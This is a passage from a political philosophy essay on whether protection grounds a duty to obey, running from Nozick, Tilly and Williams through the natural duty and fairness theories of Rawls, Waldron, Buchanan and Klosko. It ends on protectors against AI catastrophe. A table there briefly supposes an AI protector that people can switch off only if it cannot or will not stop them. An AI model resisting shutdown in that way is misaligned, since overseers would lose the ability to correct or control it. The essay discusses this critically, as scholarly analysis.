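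This dominant agency falls short of being a state for two reasons. It protects only people who pay, and some people, whom Nozick called independents, have not joined and still enforce their own rights. Suppose an independent concludes from reading tea leaves that one of the agency's clients stole his horse. Nozick's argument continues roughly as follows.

1. Everyone may resist punishment by a procedure that is unreliable or unfair, or that nobody has shown to be otherwise.
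2. Clients can authorise the agency to exercise this right for them, so it may stop the independent from punishing the man the tea leaves picked out.
3. The independent has the same right against the agency's courts. But only the agency is strong enough to impose its judgement on everyone, so it has a monopoly in fact without claiming any special right.
4. The ban puts the independent at a disadvantage, because he can no longer enforce his own rights against clients, even when he is correct about who wronged him.
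5. People who forbid a risky activity for their own safety must compensate those whom the ban disadvantages.
6. The cheapest way to compensate him is to protect him against the agency's clients, charging him no more than he would have spent on protecting himself.

The fifth step is Nozick's compensation principle. An agency that stopped after the third step would be what he called an ultraminimal state, which has a monopoly of force but protects only its paying customers. It becomes a minimal state once it also protects the independents. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains the ban by the risks that private enforcement creates for everyone else, who may suffer from open conflict or live in fear of it.

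The third step should trouble anyone who wants to distinguish right from power. Nozick admitted that two groups may each sincerely believe their own procedure is reliable and the other's is dangerous, and that no further procedure is likely to settle the matter. The stronger group's view then prevails because that group is stronger. An anarchist can also object to the sixth step, since the independent's compensation is a service he had decided not to buy. Rothbard pointed out that no actual state began in this way, and the Commonwealth certainly did not.

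Even if every step of his argument works, Nozick has shown only that the agency may use force, which makes it legitimate in the narrow sense of the word. Clients have a duty to the agency because they signed a contract, but an independent has no such duty. He must not punish people using unreliable methods such as reading tea leaves, but he owed them that before the agency existed. Nozick thought that a man might accept a court as fair and still resist its verdict if he knew that he was innocent. He also thought that soldiers must judge for themselves whether their side's cause is just, a question from which Ascham had excused ordinary people.

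Nozick also rejected the idea that benefits create debts. He wrote that someone who throws books into your house can't demand payment for them, even if you have nothing better to spend the money on. He was arguing against a general principle of fairness, but the example applies equally well to the appeal to reciprocity in the Act of January 1650.

### Tilly: charging for relief from one's own threats

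Nozick remarked that an agency that openly plundered people would have a harder time than a state, because its victims would not believe they had a duty to cooperate. The American sociologist Charles Tilly thought that European states began as something much closer to such an agency than their defenders admit. In *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985), he defined a racketeer as someone who creates a danger and then charges for reducing it, and a legitimate protector as someone who supplies a shield that people need but has little control over whether the danger appears.

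By this standard, he argued, many governments are racketeers, because they provoke or invent threats of war and because their own taxes and repression are often the biggest danger to their citizens' livelihoods. Early modern kings hired bandits to raid their enemies, and soldiers who had lived by looting in the king's service often went on looting after he dismissed them. The Percys and the Dacres, noble families on England's Scottish border, kept private armies that endangered the Crown but also held off Scottish invaders.

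Tilly took an account of the price of protection from the economic historian Frederic Lane. Suppose a prince can defend his country and keep order for 50 million pounds a year but collects 75 million in taxes. Lane called the extra 25 million tribute. Now suppose a merchant's share of the tax is 10 pounds, while his foreign competitors each pay their own princes 15 pounds for the same access to markets. The merchant is 5 pounds better off than they are, although his prince is overcharging him. Whether protection benefits someone therefore depends on the comparison, and a government will naturally choose one that makes it look good.

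This matters for the protection argument because people gain nothing when a protector relieves them of a danger he created. Suppose the armed company that drove out the mayor tells shopkeepers that it will burn any shop whose owner doesn't pay. A baker whose shop survives the year has received no benefit for which she could owe anything. If the company also catches burglars, that is a real service, and the argument can at least start from it.

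Schmitt's own footnotes contain an example of the racket. He reported a dispute over whether the German emperor's payments to the Turkish sultan were "tribute" or a "pension", and quoted the sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin, who said that rulers usually pay such pensions to stop the protector himself from invading. Schmitt used the story to show that political words are weapons, but it is better evidence against his Latin formula. In March 1939 Germany threatened to bomb Prague, occupied the Czech lands and named them a protectorate. It would be absurd to say that the Czechs owed Germany obedience because it had not bombed Prague.

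Tilly's definition of a racket is too broad in that it covers any danger that results from a government's own activities. Herz had described a "security dilemma" in which states arm because they are unsure of one another's intentions, frighten their neighbours into arming, and all end up less safe. A government in this position has helped to cause the danger it guards against, but it may be unable to end that danger by disarming unilaterally, whereas a racketeer can end his threat whenever he likes. Rous's mate was partly in the racketeer's position. A protector who could safely remove a threat by stopping what he is doing has no claim to obedience for holding it back.

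Tilly acknowledged that his essay offered "no evidence worthy of the name". A state that began as a racket may have become something better, and he believed that many had, because popular resistance forced rulers to concede real protection and accept limits on their power. If he was right, Europeans obtained protection partly by refusing to obey until they got it, which is nearly the reverse of the bargain Hobbes described.

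### Williams: what a power must be able to say to its subjects

Tilly borrowed his account of legitimacy from a fellow sociologist, Arthur Stinchcombe, for whom a ruler is legitimate if other power-holders are likely to back his decisions. His subjects' opinions matter much less. This account may predict which rulers survive, but it gives the shopkeeper no grounds for objecting to the company once the neighbouring towns have recognised it.

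The English philosopher Bernard Williams made the subjects central again. In his essay "Realism and Moralism in Political Theory", published in 2005, two years after his death, he objected to theories that first settle what is morally right and then apply the answer to politics. He agreed with Hobbes that the first political question is how to secure order, safety and the conditions for cooperation, because people cannot deal with any other until they have some answer to it. They have to keep answering it, since order can break down again.

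Hobbes thought order was so hard to secure that a ruler who managed it needed little further justification. Williams disagreed, arguing that people want a state so that others won't terrorise them, and that a ruler who terrorises them is therefore part of the problem the state was supposed to solve. For his power to count as a solution, he must be able to explain to each person he claims to rule why it is one, and the explanation cannot just be that he won power. Williams called this requirement the basic legitimation demand.

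Williams's example of rulers who did not try to meet it was ancient Sparta, which treated its helots, a conquered population of forced labourers, as an enemy within. The Spartans had power over the helots but no authority. Hobbes thought the same of a captor who keeps a prisoner in chains, because the prisoner has not promised anything. Williams's test was whether the captor had offered the prisoner anything besides force.

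A justification can be acceptable without persuading everyone, and what people find acceptable changes over time. In 1649 many people could take seriously the claim that God had shown his will in battle, though few modern citizens could. Williams thought that only some kind of liberal state could meet the demand in modern conditions, but he did not conclude that every earlier state had been illegitimate.

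A ruler might try to meet the demand by manufacturing agreement. Williams ruled this out with what he called the critical theory principle, under which people's acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the power that needs justifying has produced it. If the armed company took over the town's school and newspaper and taught for twenty years that the mayor had been planning a massacre, a generation might grow up grateful to the company. Their gratitude would be sincere, but it wouldn't justify the company's rule, because the company had produced it.

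Williams's principle extends Locke's point about extorted promises to beliefs, which people can hold without feeling any pressure. It is harder to apply because every government influences what its citizens believe, if only by running schools. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams suggested asking whether people would give up a belief if they understood how they had come to hold it. A woman who learned at a state school that the courts are fair can still believe this after finding out who wrote the textbook, because she can watch the courts at work. People would stop believing the story about the massacre if they learned where it came from. Many cases will fall in between, especially among people who have never lived under any other government.

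Critics have asked where the demand comes from. Charles Larmore argued in "What Is Political Philosophy?" (2013) that Williams was relying on a moral principle about when people may use force on one another, and so had not put politics before morality. Williams had anticipated this objection and replied that if the demand was moral, it was part of what politics is and did not come from a theory outside it. Edward Hall defended him along these lines in 2015. In 2018, Jonathan Leader Maynard and Alex Worsnip rejected the broader idea that politics has its own kind of "ought".

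The critics have a point, because telling a tyrant that terror is not really politics gives him no reason to stop. But the protection argument can use Williams's demand without settling this dispute. A gunman who only wants money need not offer his victim a justification, but a ruler who says that people have a duty to obey him is making a claim about right, and they can fairly ask him to support it. *The Grand Case of Conscience Stated*, a Presbyterian pamphlet of 1649, drew the same line between a conqueror and a lawful authority.

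Other realists have tried to keep Williams's test without the moral principle. In "Ideology Critique without Morality" (2023), Uğur Aytaç and Enzo Rossi argue that rulers who shape people's beliefs about their right to rule are acting as judges in their own case. The resulting beliefs are unreliable, whatever one thinks about the morality of domination. This objection is simpler than Williams's and probably safer, but it proves less, because an unreliable source can still be right. Townspeople who read in the company's newspaper that the company keeps burglars away may have read something true.

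## Natural duty theories since 1971 compared with the protection argument

The most influential of the moral theories of politics that Bernard Williams opposed is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999), first published in 1971. John Rawls, an American philosopher, thought that people have a duty to obey a reasonably just government even if they never agreed to it. On this view, the duty comes from the importance of justice, and protection is only one of the things a just government provides.

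### A duty that nobody has to accept

Rawls distinguished obligations from natural duties. People take on obligations through voluntary acts, such as making a promise, joining a game or running for office. Natural duties bind people whether or not they have agreed to them, so a man who walks past a drowning child cannot excuse himself by saying that he never agreed to help. These duties hold between people in general, not only between members of the same club or country.

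One of these natural duties is the duty of justice. It requires people to support and comply with just institutions "that exist and apply to us", and to help set up just institutions where none exist, if doing so is not too burdensome. Even an imperfect government has a claim on its citizens if it is "as just as it is reasonable to expect in the circumstances".

Rawls agreed with Hume that most people have never voluntarily accepted the government they were born under. He concluded that citizens in general have no political obligation "strictly speaking", meaning a duty they have taken on themselves. But he thought that citizens of a just state have a natural duty to obey it, which is a political obligation in the broader sense.

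Rawls tested principles of this kind by imagining people choosing them without knowing what place they would have in society. He thought these people would gain nothing by making the duty to obey depend on each citizen's acceptance. They would already have chosen principles that guarantee everyone equal liberties, so they would not need to withhold consent as a defence against tyranny. Requiring acceptance would also make a just government less stable, because people do their part more willingly when they expect others to do theirs, and everyone would wonder which of their neighbours had accepted the duty. The state might then have to rely more on force.

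This theory excludes many of the promises to conquerors that Hobbes defended. For Rawls, no promise can bind anyone to "autocratic and arbitrary forms of government". Locke had asked how the conqueror obtained the promise, but Rawls asked what kind of government it was meant to support. Even a freely given promise would therefore not oblige anyone to obey a tyrant.

### Which government applies to us?

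If New Zealand and France are both just, a duty to support just institutions gives a New Zealander as much reason to support the French government as her own. Yet most people think they owe their own country something they do not owe every other just country. This is the particularity problem. A theory based on consent avoids it, because a New Zealander who has promised to obey her own government has made no such promise to the French government.

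In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, Simmons (1979) asked what Rawls's words "apply to us" mean and whether they solve the problem. He imagined that some people in Montana set up an Institute for the Advancement of Philosophers, which circulates papers, finds jobs and pays unemployment benefits. It treats everyone justly and is funded by members' dues. It then expands eastward and asks Simmons, a philosopher, for money. The Institute applies to him in the weak sense that he fits its description of a philosopher, but he does not think he has a duty to pay.

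In the next version of the story, philosophers have had to move to a reservation in Gary, Indiana, where the Institute enforces rules against plagiarism and bad logic and counts every child born there as a philosopher. The Institute now applies to those children in a territorial sense. But a child does not choose where she is born, and Simmons thought that growing up under the Institute's rules still gave her no duty to follow them. The Institute would apply to her in the strong sense, which does create a duty, only if she joined, took office or willingly accepted substantial benefits.

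This puts Rawls in a difficult position.

1. If an institution applies to everyone in the territory where it enforces its rules, it applies to all citizens, but this does not explain why they have a duty to comply.
2. If it applies only to people who have consented or willingly accepted benefits, those acts explain the duty, but most citizens have not performed them.
3. If Rawls leaves out the words "apply to us", the duty extends to just institutions everywhere and ties nobody to one state.

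Simmons accepted the third version as a real but modest duty to support just institutions when doing so requires little sacrifice. People can usually help nearby institutions most easily, just as they can most easily help an injured person on their own street. He denied that this duty amounts to a duty to obey. He also thought Rawls had overlooked part of the purpose of consent, which was supposed to protect people from any government they did not want, including a just one.

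The reservation is an even greater problem for de facto theory. The Institute rules there in the way de facto writers thought sufficient, by enforcing its rules on everyone within reach. If that does not create a duty when the rules are just, it is hard to see how it could when they are unjust. But the example also favours Simmons, because nobody needs an Institute for philosophers, whereas people who share a river do need a way to settle who may take water from it.

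### Neighbours, rivals and control

This need is central to the reply in Jeremy Waldron's *Special Ties and Natural Duties* (1993). He discussed only duties to just institutions because he wanted to show that Rawls's theory works at least for them. He admitted that this restriction was a bit artificial.

Waldron began with a case that consent cannot easily explain. In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, killing an activist. French officials were unhelpful to the New Zealand police, and many people believed they had urged the agents to lie in court. France then persuaded its allies to press New Zealand to release the agents. The bombing would have been wrong even if New Zealand had had no laws. Waldron thought it was also wrong to obstruct the trial, although the officials in Paris had never agreed to respect New Zealand's courts. He conceded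 that the French police might have expected New Zealand's help in other cases, so reciprocity could partly explain why the obstruction was wrong. But he thought everyone, everywhere, has a duty not to undermine just institutions.

To explain why citizens owe more than this to their own institutions, Waldron argued that a principle of justice can be limited in range. A father who divides a cake equally among his five children need not give a slice to the boy watching over the fence, if parents in the neighbourhood have agreed to feed their own children. He took his reason for limiting justice to one country from Immanuel Kant. People who live side by side will claim the same land and water, and even well-meaning people will disagree about what is fair, so they risk fighting until they have a common judge. They cannot wait for a judge with authority over the whole world, so they must settle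 matters with their neighbours first. Waldron thought such arrangements were provisional, and he doubted that New Zealanders could complain if a poor Bangladeshi interfered with their system to bring about a fairer worldwide one.

Suppose a court has to divide a fund equally between two people. It can succeed only if neither takes more than half, both accept its ruling on what half is, and nobody else sabotages it. Waldron called the two people insiders because the court exists to do justice to their claims. He called everyone else outsiders. A Frenchwoman in Paris, for example, is an outsider to New Zealand's courts. She must not bribe their judges, but she need not help pay for the courts.

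For Waldron, an institution applies to people when its purpose includes settling the claims they inevitably have against one another, not merely when it enforces rules where they live. Simmons could therefore ignore the Institute's letter, because justice does not require anyone to subsidise philosophers. Waldron accepted the awkward consequence that, if the people in Montana had instead set up the only effective organisation giving homeless people what justice entitled them to, everyone might have to send the amount it asked for.

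*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* argues that Waldron confused the duty of justice with the duty not to harm, and that his distinction between insiders and outsiders fails without help from a theory of fairness. The first criticism has some force against the *Rainbow Warrior* example, because a duty not to sabotage a court requires much less than a duty to comply with it. The second is most plausible for taxes. A resident needs a judge to settle disputes with her neighbours, but the simplest reason for her to help pay the judge is that her neighbours do.

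Even if people need one institution to settle their disputes, they still have to know which organisation may do it. Waldron thought the organisation must be just and effective, and that people must have a good reason to recognise it instead of a rival. He wrote, "No one, surely, is morally bound to support a lost cause", and applied this to collapsing old regimes and governments in exile. By this standard, Charles II would have had no claim on the English while he was in France, even if his government would have been just.

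He called the remaining condition legitimacy, by which he meant more than that the organisation may rule by force. Two just systems cannot both run the same town, any more than half the traffic can keep left and half keep right, so people need something that makes one system the obvious choice. Usually one organisation dominates the territory unchallenged, and that is enough. If there is a contest, people may have reason to choose the more powerful side or the more popular one. Popular support counts here as a nomination, not a promise, so a majority can settle the matter even for those who disagreed and for foreigners.

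Rous thought that a government had a claim to obedience once it had shut out every rival, whereas in Waldron's theory de facto control only helps to show people which just institution they should support. Control is like the sign over a shop door, which shows a customer where to pay her debt but is not why she owes it. Waldron's theory therefore gives people no duty to support an unjust government, even one in complete control. Waldron is closer to Hume, who thought that people settle on one ruler by looking for something everyone can recognise.

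The difference is smaller than it first appears, because Waldron's reasons for having only one government include the danger of violence, which was Rous's main reason for obeying any government. A civil war that removes an unfair ruler can be just as destructive as one that removes a fair ruler. Waldron can reply that this is a reason not to start a war, and that people can avoid starting one without supporting the ruler. That is right, but it gives people under seriously unjust governments little guidance about which orders to follow.

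### Permission to rule without a right to be obeyed

In *Political Legitimacy and Democracy*, Buchanan (2002) thought philosophers had been trying to prove too much. He separated legitimacy from authority. A government is legitimate if it is morally justified in trying to be the only body that makes and enforces law in a territory. It has authority only if it also has a right to be obeyed, so that anyone who disobeys wrongs it or, on another version, their fellow citizens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Political Legitimacy* includes him among those who think citizens of a legitimate government have political obligations only if further conditions hold.

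Buchanan concluded from the work of Simmons and others that virtually no government has a right to its citizens' obedience. He did not think this would lead to anarchy, because people usually have other strong reasons to follow the law. In his view, a theory of political power has to explain when someone may rule and when people have good enough reason to comply, and it can usually do both without showing that the government has a right to obedience.

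His test of legitimacy requires a ruler to

- do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under his power;
- protect them by means that respect those same rights;
- not have gained power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler.

Where a country has the institutions for it, the government must also have democratic authorisation. In that case, Buchanan thought, citizens owe compliance to one another rather than to the government.

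He based the test on a stronger version of Rawls's duty. He argued that everyone has a limited moral obligation to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights. Buchanan added that nobody has a right against being made to do what such a basic duty of justice requires. A government that protects these rights may therefore force people to support it, even if they have not consented.

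Of these recent writers, Buchanan comes closest to saying that protection justifies power. By his definition, even an army occupying a country whose state has collapsed might rule it legitimately. But keeping order is not enough. A ruler who fails to protect a minority from mobs fails the first condition, and one who stops the mobs by torturing suspects fails the second. A ruler who meets the conditions may govern but is not owed loyalty for that reason alone. On this view, the Commonwealth might have gained the right to jail burglars and collect taxes for the courts, but a man who refused to promise to be faithful to it would not have wronged it.

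The condition about usurpers does not exclude someone who overthrows a tyrant. Buchanan does not count him as a usurper, even if he has no title to rule, because a tyrant is not a legitimate ruler. The argument about 1649 would then be about how Charles I had treated his subjects, as Parliament's Declaration had tried to make it. Because the condition concerns how a ruler came to power, read strictly it would disqualify a usurper for as long as he ruled, however well he governed, but not a successor who took over from him peacefully.

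### Fair shares of what nobody can do without

George Klosko's theory of fairness is the closest modern version of the appeal to reciprocity in the Act of January 1650. It starts from a principle stated by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in 1955, that when people carry out a joint enterprise by accepting limits on their freedom, those who benefit should accept the same limits.

The principle is easy to apply when a group can exclude others. If four people dig a well, they can refuse water to a neighbour who would not help, and she can decide whether the water is worth the digging. But nobody can decline clean air or national defence while living in the country that provides it. Nozick's objection to charging people for benefits they never asked for applies here. In an example that Klosko (1987) discusses in *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, a man's neighbours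 set up a neighbourhood loudspeaker system, and each of the 364 others spends a day providing the entertainment. He has enjoyed listening, but when his turn comes he would rather not give up a day, and Nozick thought he was free to refuse.

Klosko pointed out that Nozick's examples all involve things people can easily do without. In place of the loudspeakers, he imagined a small territory whose neighbours have declared that they will massacre everyone in it. The inhabitants organise compulsory military service and long spells of reserve duty. One man would prefer to go about his business, and because enough others serve, he will be safe whether or not he serves. He never asked for this protection and cannot avoid it. Klosko thought there could be little doubt that the man is still obliged to do his part, unless he has a strong excuse such as poor health.

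In *Fair Play, Reciprocity, and Natural Duties of Justice* (2020), Klosko still uses three conditions for an obligation of this kind.

1. The good must be worth the effort that its recipients put into providing it.
2. People must be able to presume that it is indispensable for a satisfactory life.
3. The benefits and burdens must be fairly distributed.

Under the first condition, people need not fight for hopeless causes. At the Alamo in 1836, a Mexican army surrounded a small garrison that had almost no chance of holding out. Klosko thought the defenders could not have obliged anyone to stay, and noted that their commander let anyone who wished try to escape. The third condition matters more for political theory, because a government that shares out burdens unfairly can lose its claim to obedience even if it keeps people safe.

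This answers Nozick's examples, but governments also provide roads and parks, which people could do without. Klosko argued that a scheme that provides indispensable goods may add others, as long as the whole package remains fair and its benefits outweigh its burdens. That seems to revive the loudspeaker objection, since neighbours who also ran the only fire brigade could apparently require the man to give up his day. Simmons had raised a more basic doubt, that few people think of their country as a cooperative venture or obey its laws out of fair play. But the man in the besieged territory would be taking advantage of those who serve even if they served only because the law made them.

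Klosko (1994), in *Political Obligation and the Natural Duties of Justice*, used the same idea against Rawls. Natural duties to help others usually have a limit. People should pull a child out of a pond, but they need not run into a burning building. States ask for heavy taxes and sometimes for people's lives. If the duty of justice has the usual limit, it is too weak to support these demands. If it has no such limit, Klosko thought only the receipt of indispensable benefits could make it so strong, and it would then hold among those who share the benefits rather than among human beings in general. Rawls's defenders could answer that some natural duties are very strong, since a person must not kill an innocent even to save himself. But that is a duty to refrain, and it is harder to find a natural duty to act that demands as much as conscription.

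For Klosko, people owe this duty to the fellow citizens whose efforts provide the benefits. In the argument of 1650, subjects owed obedience to the government because it protected them. Klosko's protectors are the soldiers, taxpayers and law-abiding neighbours, and the government is more like the treasurer of a club. If someone seizes the treasurer's post, the members may still owe one another their dues, but they do not owe them to the new treasurer himself.

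Klosko also considered protection by a foreign power. In the mid-1980s New Zealand refused to let ships carrying nuclear weapons use its harbours, while its Western allies' nuclear weapons continued to protect it. To show that New Zealand was shirking an obligation, the allies would have had to prove that its people could not have survived without those weapons, which Klosko thought would be difficult. Even with that proof, New Zealanders would have owed the allies' citizens a share of the effort, which is much less than owing obedience to the American government.

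Klosko later combined fairness with a natural duty of justice and a principle of the common good in *Multiple Principles of Political Obligation* (2004), so that different principles can support different services of the state.

### How the theories differ

The table uses Rous to represent de facto theory because he relied least on consent. It leaves out Buchanan, whose main question was when a government may rule.

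| Question | De facto theory (Rous) | Fairness (Klosko) | Natural duty (Rawls and Waldron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What grounds the duty? | The need to avoid confusion, and God's command to obey the powers that exist | Receiving indispensable benefits that other people work to provide | The importance of justice, which people cannot secure without institutions |
| To whom do people owe it? | The power that governs | The fellow citizens who help to provide the benefits | People in general |
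| Does justice matter? | It limits which orders people should follow, but the government itself may be unlawful | Yes, the scheme must share benefits and burdens fairly | Yes, the government must be just, or as just as people can reasonably expect |
| What if a rival could protect people equally well? | They should obey the one in control | They owe their share to the people already carrying the burden, if the scheme is fair | If both are just, they should support the one that is dominant or more widely accepted; if only one is just, only that one can have a claim |
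| What ends the duty? | The government loses control | The benefits stop, cost too much or become unfairly shared | The government becomes too unjust or can no longer do its work |

When two powers could protect people equally well, the protection argument gives those people no reason to prefer either. De facto writers chose the one already in control, but that choice is then justified by its control and the danger of removing it, rather than by protection as the argument intended.

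### An orderly usurper and a fairer claimant

Suppose the armed company that drove out the mayor now keeps perfect order. Nobody has been burgled since it arrived, and the courts enforce every contract. But people in the riverside quarter pay double taxes and may not sue anyone from the rest of town. The elected mayor is living in the next village with enough trained constables to keep order equally well, and he would treat the riverside quarter like the rest of town.

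Rous would tell the residents to obey the company's lawful orders. Hobbes would go further, and might require them to help defend the company against the mayor. As long as the company kept the mayor out, neither would think it mattered that he could protect them just as well.

On Klosko's theory, the riverside residents owe the company's scheme nothing, because it shares the burdens so unfairly. It is harder to say what people in the favoured quarter owe, because he holds that everyone's obligations end when a scheme as a whole becomes unfair, but also that mistreatment of some people need not release all the others. If the favoured residents still owe their share, they owe it to their neighbours, including the riverside residents, who have been paying part of it for them.

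For Rawls, the mayor's presence changes what people can reasonably expect. The double tax might be part of the best government available if the only alternative to the company were a gang of bandits, but a fairer government is available in the next village. The residents would therefore have no duty of justice to comply with the company, and they would have a duty to help the mayor return if they could do so without much sacrifice.

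Waldron's conditions give a less simple answer, because the company is not just and the mayor is not yet effective. Whether he can become effective depends partly on whether people will obey him. Suppose the town has 1,000 adults and he could govern once 600 of them followed his orders. If only 50 do, the company will punish them and nothing will change, so nobody else has a duty to join them. If everyone can see that 600 are ready to obey, he has a realistic chance of governing, and the other 400 should support him too. Waldron thought that when nearly everybody knows which of two systems most people would choose, that knowledge can settle which one to support. A trustworthy secret ballot might therefore help the mayor more than hiring another hundred constables, because it would show people how many others support him.

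The company also fails Buchanan's test, and so has no permission to rule, because it wrongly deposed a legitimate mayor and closes the courts to the riverside residents when their neighbours wrong them. Its ban on burglary is still a good rule, and the residents should follow it for the same reasons as before.

All these answers are harder to act on if the company would fight to stay. A week of fighting in the streets could kill many people who have no strong views about the mayor, which is a serious reason to leave the company alone. But the company, like the mate on Rous's ship, could end the danger by standing aside. The residents may have to keep quiet for one another's sake without owing the company anything.

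Now suppose the company reforms. It taxes both quarters equally, opens the courts to everyone and lets an elected council govern, but it still won't let the mayor finish his term. Waldron would presumably tell the residents to support the new government, because it is just, effective and in control. Buchanan's third condition still counts against it. Waldron's answer is useful to a resident deciding whether to pay her taxes, but it also means that someone who seizes a town and then governs it fairly can gain a claim to its support quite quickly. Edward Gee worried about rewarding usurpers in this way. Buchanan's condition avoids that reward, but it implies that the government of a fair and well-run town has no right to govern.

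## Could protection against an AI catastrophe create a duty to obey the protector?

The armed company in the town kept burglars away. Some researchers fear a much greater danger, that artificial intelligence (AI) will kill most people or leave nobody able to govern. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. According to the paper, most experts who give such warnings say only that nobody can rule the catastrophe out, not that it is likely.

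If somebody could prevent an AI catastrophe, everyone else would live under their protection, which would raise again the question debated in 1649 of whether protection creates a duty to obey. None of the writers on AI discussed below argues that it would. The case for such a duty and the conditions that test it are both reconstructions from the older debate.

### The argument at its strongest

1. Without protection, AI would sooner or later cause a catastrophe that few people would survive.
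2. One protector prevents it, and nobody else could.
3. The protection works only if everybody follows the protector's instructions, because one person who ignores them could cause the catastrophe.
4. People owe obedience to whoever alone keeps them alive in this way.
5. Therefore everyone owes the protector obedience.

The third step repairs two weaknesses in the older arguments. Hume could not quite explain why it was wrong for one man to quietly ignore the government, since society would survive it, but society might not survive if his disobedience could lead to an AI catastrophe. Ascham relied on a right of self-preservation, which a man may choose not to use, but nobody may give up his neighbours' lives along with his own.

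In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) describes a world in which the third step would be true. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys civilisation unless people take extraordinary precautions. One kind of black ball would let almost anybody destroy a city with ordinary materials. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do this even if they were certain to be caught, which today would mean more than 8,000 people. Another kind would tempt states to strike first, and he names AI among the technologies that might do this.

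Punishment would not deter such people, so Bostrom identifies two more general remedies. One is policing good enough to stop almost every attempt in advance, and the other is a global authority strong enough to make states cooperate. For his purposes, he says, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose a scheme on everybody else in an emergency.

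He doesn't say anybody would have a duty to obey that superpower. He doesn't judge whether the remedies are worth their dangers, and he says the power to impose them need not rest on fully legitimate means. His paper supports the first three steps for some possible technologies, but it doesn't defend the fourth.

The third step doesn't supply one either. Suppose a village lies below sea level, and a farmer who digs in the wrong place could drown everybody. If only one engineer understands the sea bank, he must take her word about where it is weak. But he owes this care to his neighbours, and that doesn't entitle her to tell him how to vote. If she retires, he must take the same care on her replacement's advice.

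### Four possible protectors

The protector could be a state, a company, an alliance of states or an AI system. These differ in what, besides protection, could support their claim to obedience, and in how people could remove them.

| Protector | What else might support its claim | How people could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A state | Its laws and elections, but only at home | Its citizens could vote the government out; foreigners could not |
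| A company | Contracts with its customers | A government could regulate it or take it over, if the government were still the stronger of the two |
| An alliance of states | Treaties that its members have signed | Members could withdraw or change the terms |
| An AI system | Whatever mandate people had given it | People could switch it off, if it could not or would not stop them |

A democratic state has the best claim to its own citizens' obedience, but mostly because it is their state. With foreigners, it would be in the same position as Bostrom's superpower. At most, they might owe it a share of the effort, as in Klosko's example of New Zealand and its nuclear-armed allies.

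Companies are harder to place. Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, compare AI governance with the theories of Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau, Rawls and Nozick. They find that none of the five anticipated private firms operating across borders and doing things states used to do, such as checking people's identities. On their reading, Hobbes judged a ruler by his ability to keep the peace, and his idea of tacit consent is indistinguishable from the submission of people who have no choice. Their example is an automated welfare system, which people cannot refuse without losing the money they live on.

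This makes Hobbes sound more like Nedham than he was, but the objection still holds, because Hobbes accepted living openly under a conqueror as a sign of submission. Chung and Schiff keep his demand for a clearly identified authority, but they want people to know whom to hold responsible rather than whom to obey. They propose that every AI system a government uses should have a named person or body that is legally accountable for it.

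An AI system might seem to have a claim that the other three lack, because it could know far more than anybody else about how to prevent the catastrophe. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, examines an imaginary system that is much more capable than any human institution but has authority only over a limited field, such as watching for threats to human survival. Human institutions control everything else, can suspend or dissolve the system, and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost assumes that the system tries to do its job, but still finds serious failures on four of six tests, including legitimacy.

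One reason is an objection that Rost takes from the philosopher David Estlund. Somebody may know better than I do what I should do, but that doesn't by itself give them a right to make me do it. Estlund calls the mistake of assuming it does the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost's example is a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a program that predicts whether offenders will commit more crimes. The program could inform a sentence but not determine it. That restriction would have made sense even if the predictions had been excellent, though later research found them no better than those of untrained volunteers.

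The best answer to Estlund, and the most promising argument for a real duty to obey, comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose theory Rost also discusses. Raz thought that an authority is legitimate when following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. Everyone already has a reason not to cause a catastrophe, so a protector who reliably knew how to avoid one could have authority over how people avoid it. But that authority would cover only instructions that help prevent the catastrophe, and Rost points out that people must be able to judge the authority's record for themselves.

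### Exclusive control

The argument begins with a protector whom nobody could replace. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted the release of a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the model could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. The restriction protected people by keeping the model from criminals, but this protection lasts only until somebody else builds an equally capable one. By September OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was in much the same position. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model.

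On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. They pointed out that American labs "are not the only research labs".

The remedy, switching to newer encryption standards based on different mathematics, was even less exclusive than the knowledge. The US standards agency had already set these standards, and a bank or a foreign government can adopt them without either company's permission. The companies urged everyone to do so. Nobody has to obey the companies to benefit from whatever protection they gave by finding the flaws and reporting them to the US government.

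A future protector might have a real monopoly on protection, but this would not obviously strengthen its claim to obedience. If an island has only one doctor, the islanders have excellent reasons to take her medical advice. But being the only doctor mainly gives *her* a duty to treat them. If she refused to set broken legs until the patients promised to obey her, she would be abusing her position.

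### Protection that nobody can see

Nobody can count the AI catastrophes that a protector has prevented, so its protection is harder to verify than that of a garrison that keeps burglars out. Residents can judge the garrison because they know what burglary is like and how often it used to happen.

Suppose a protector claims to have cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 2% to 0.8%. The chance of getting through ten years safely is 0.992¹⁰, or about 92%, if the claim is true, and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if the protector has no effect. Ten safe years therefore favour the claim by only 1.13 to one. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should now put the chance that the claim is true at about 53%. It would take nearly 250 safe years for the evidence to favour the claim by twenty to one.

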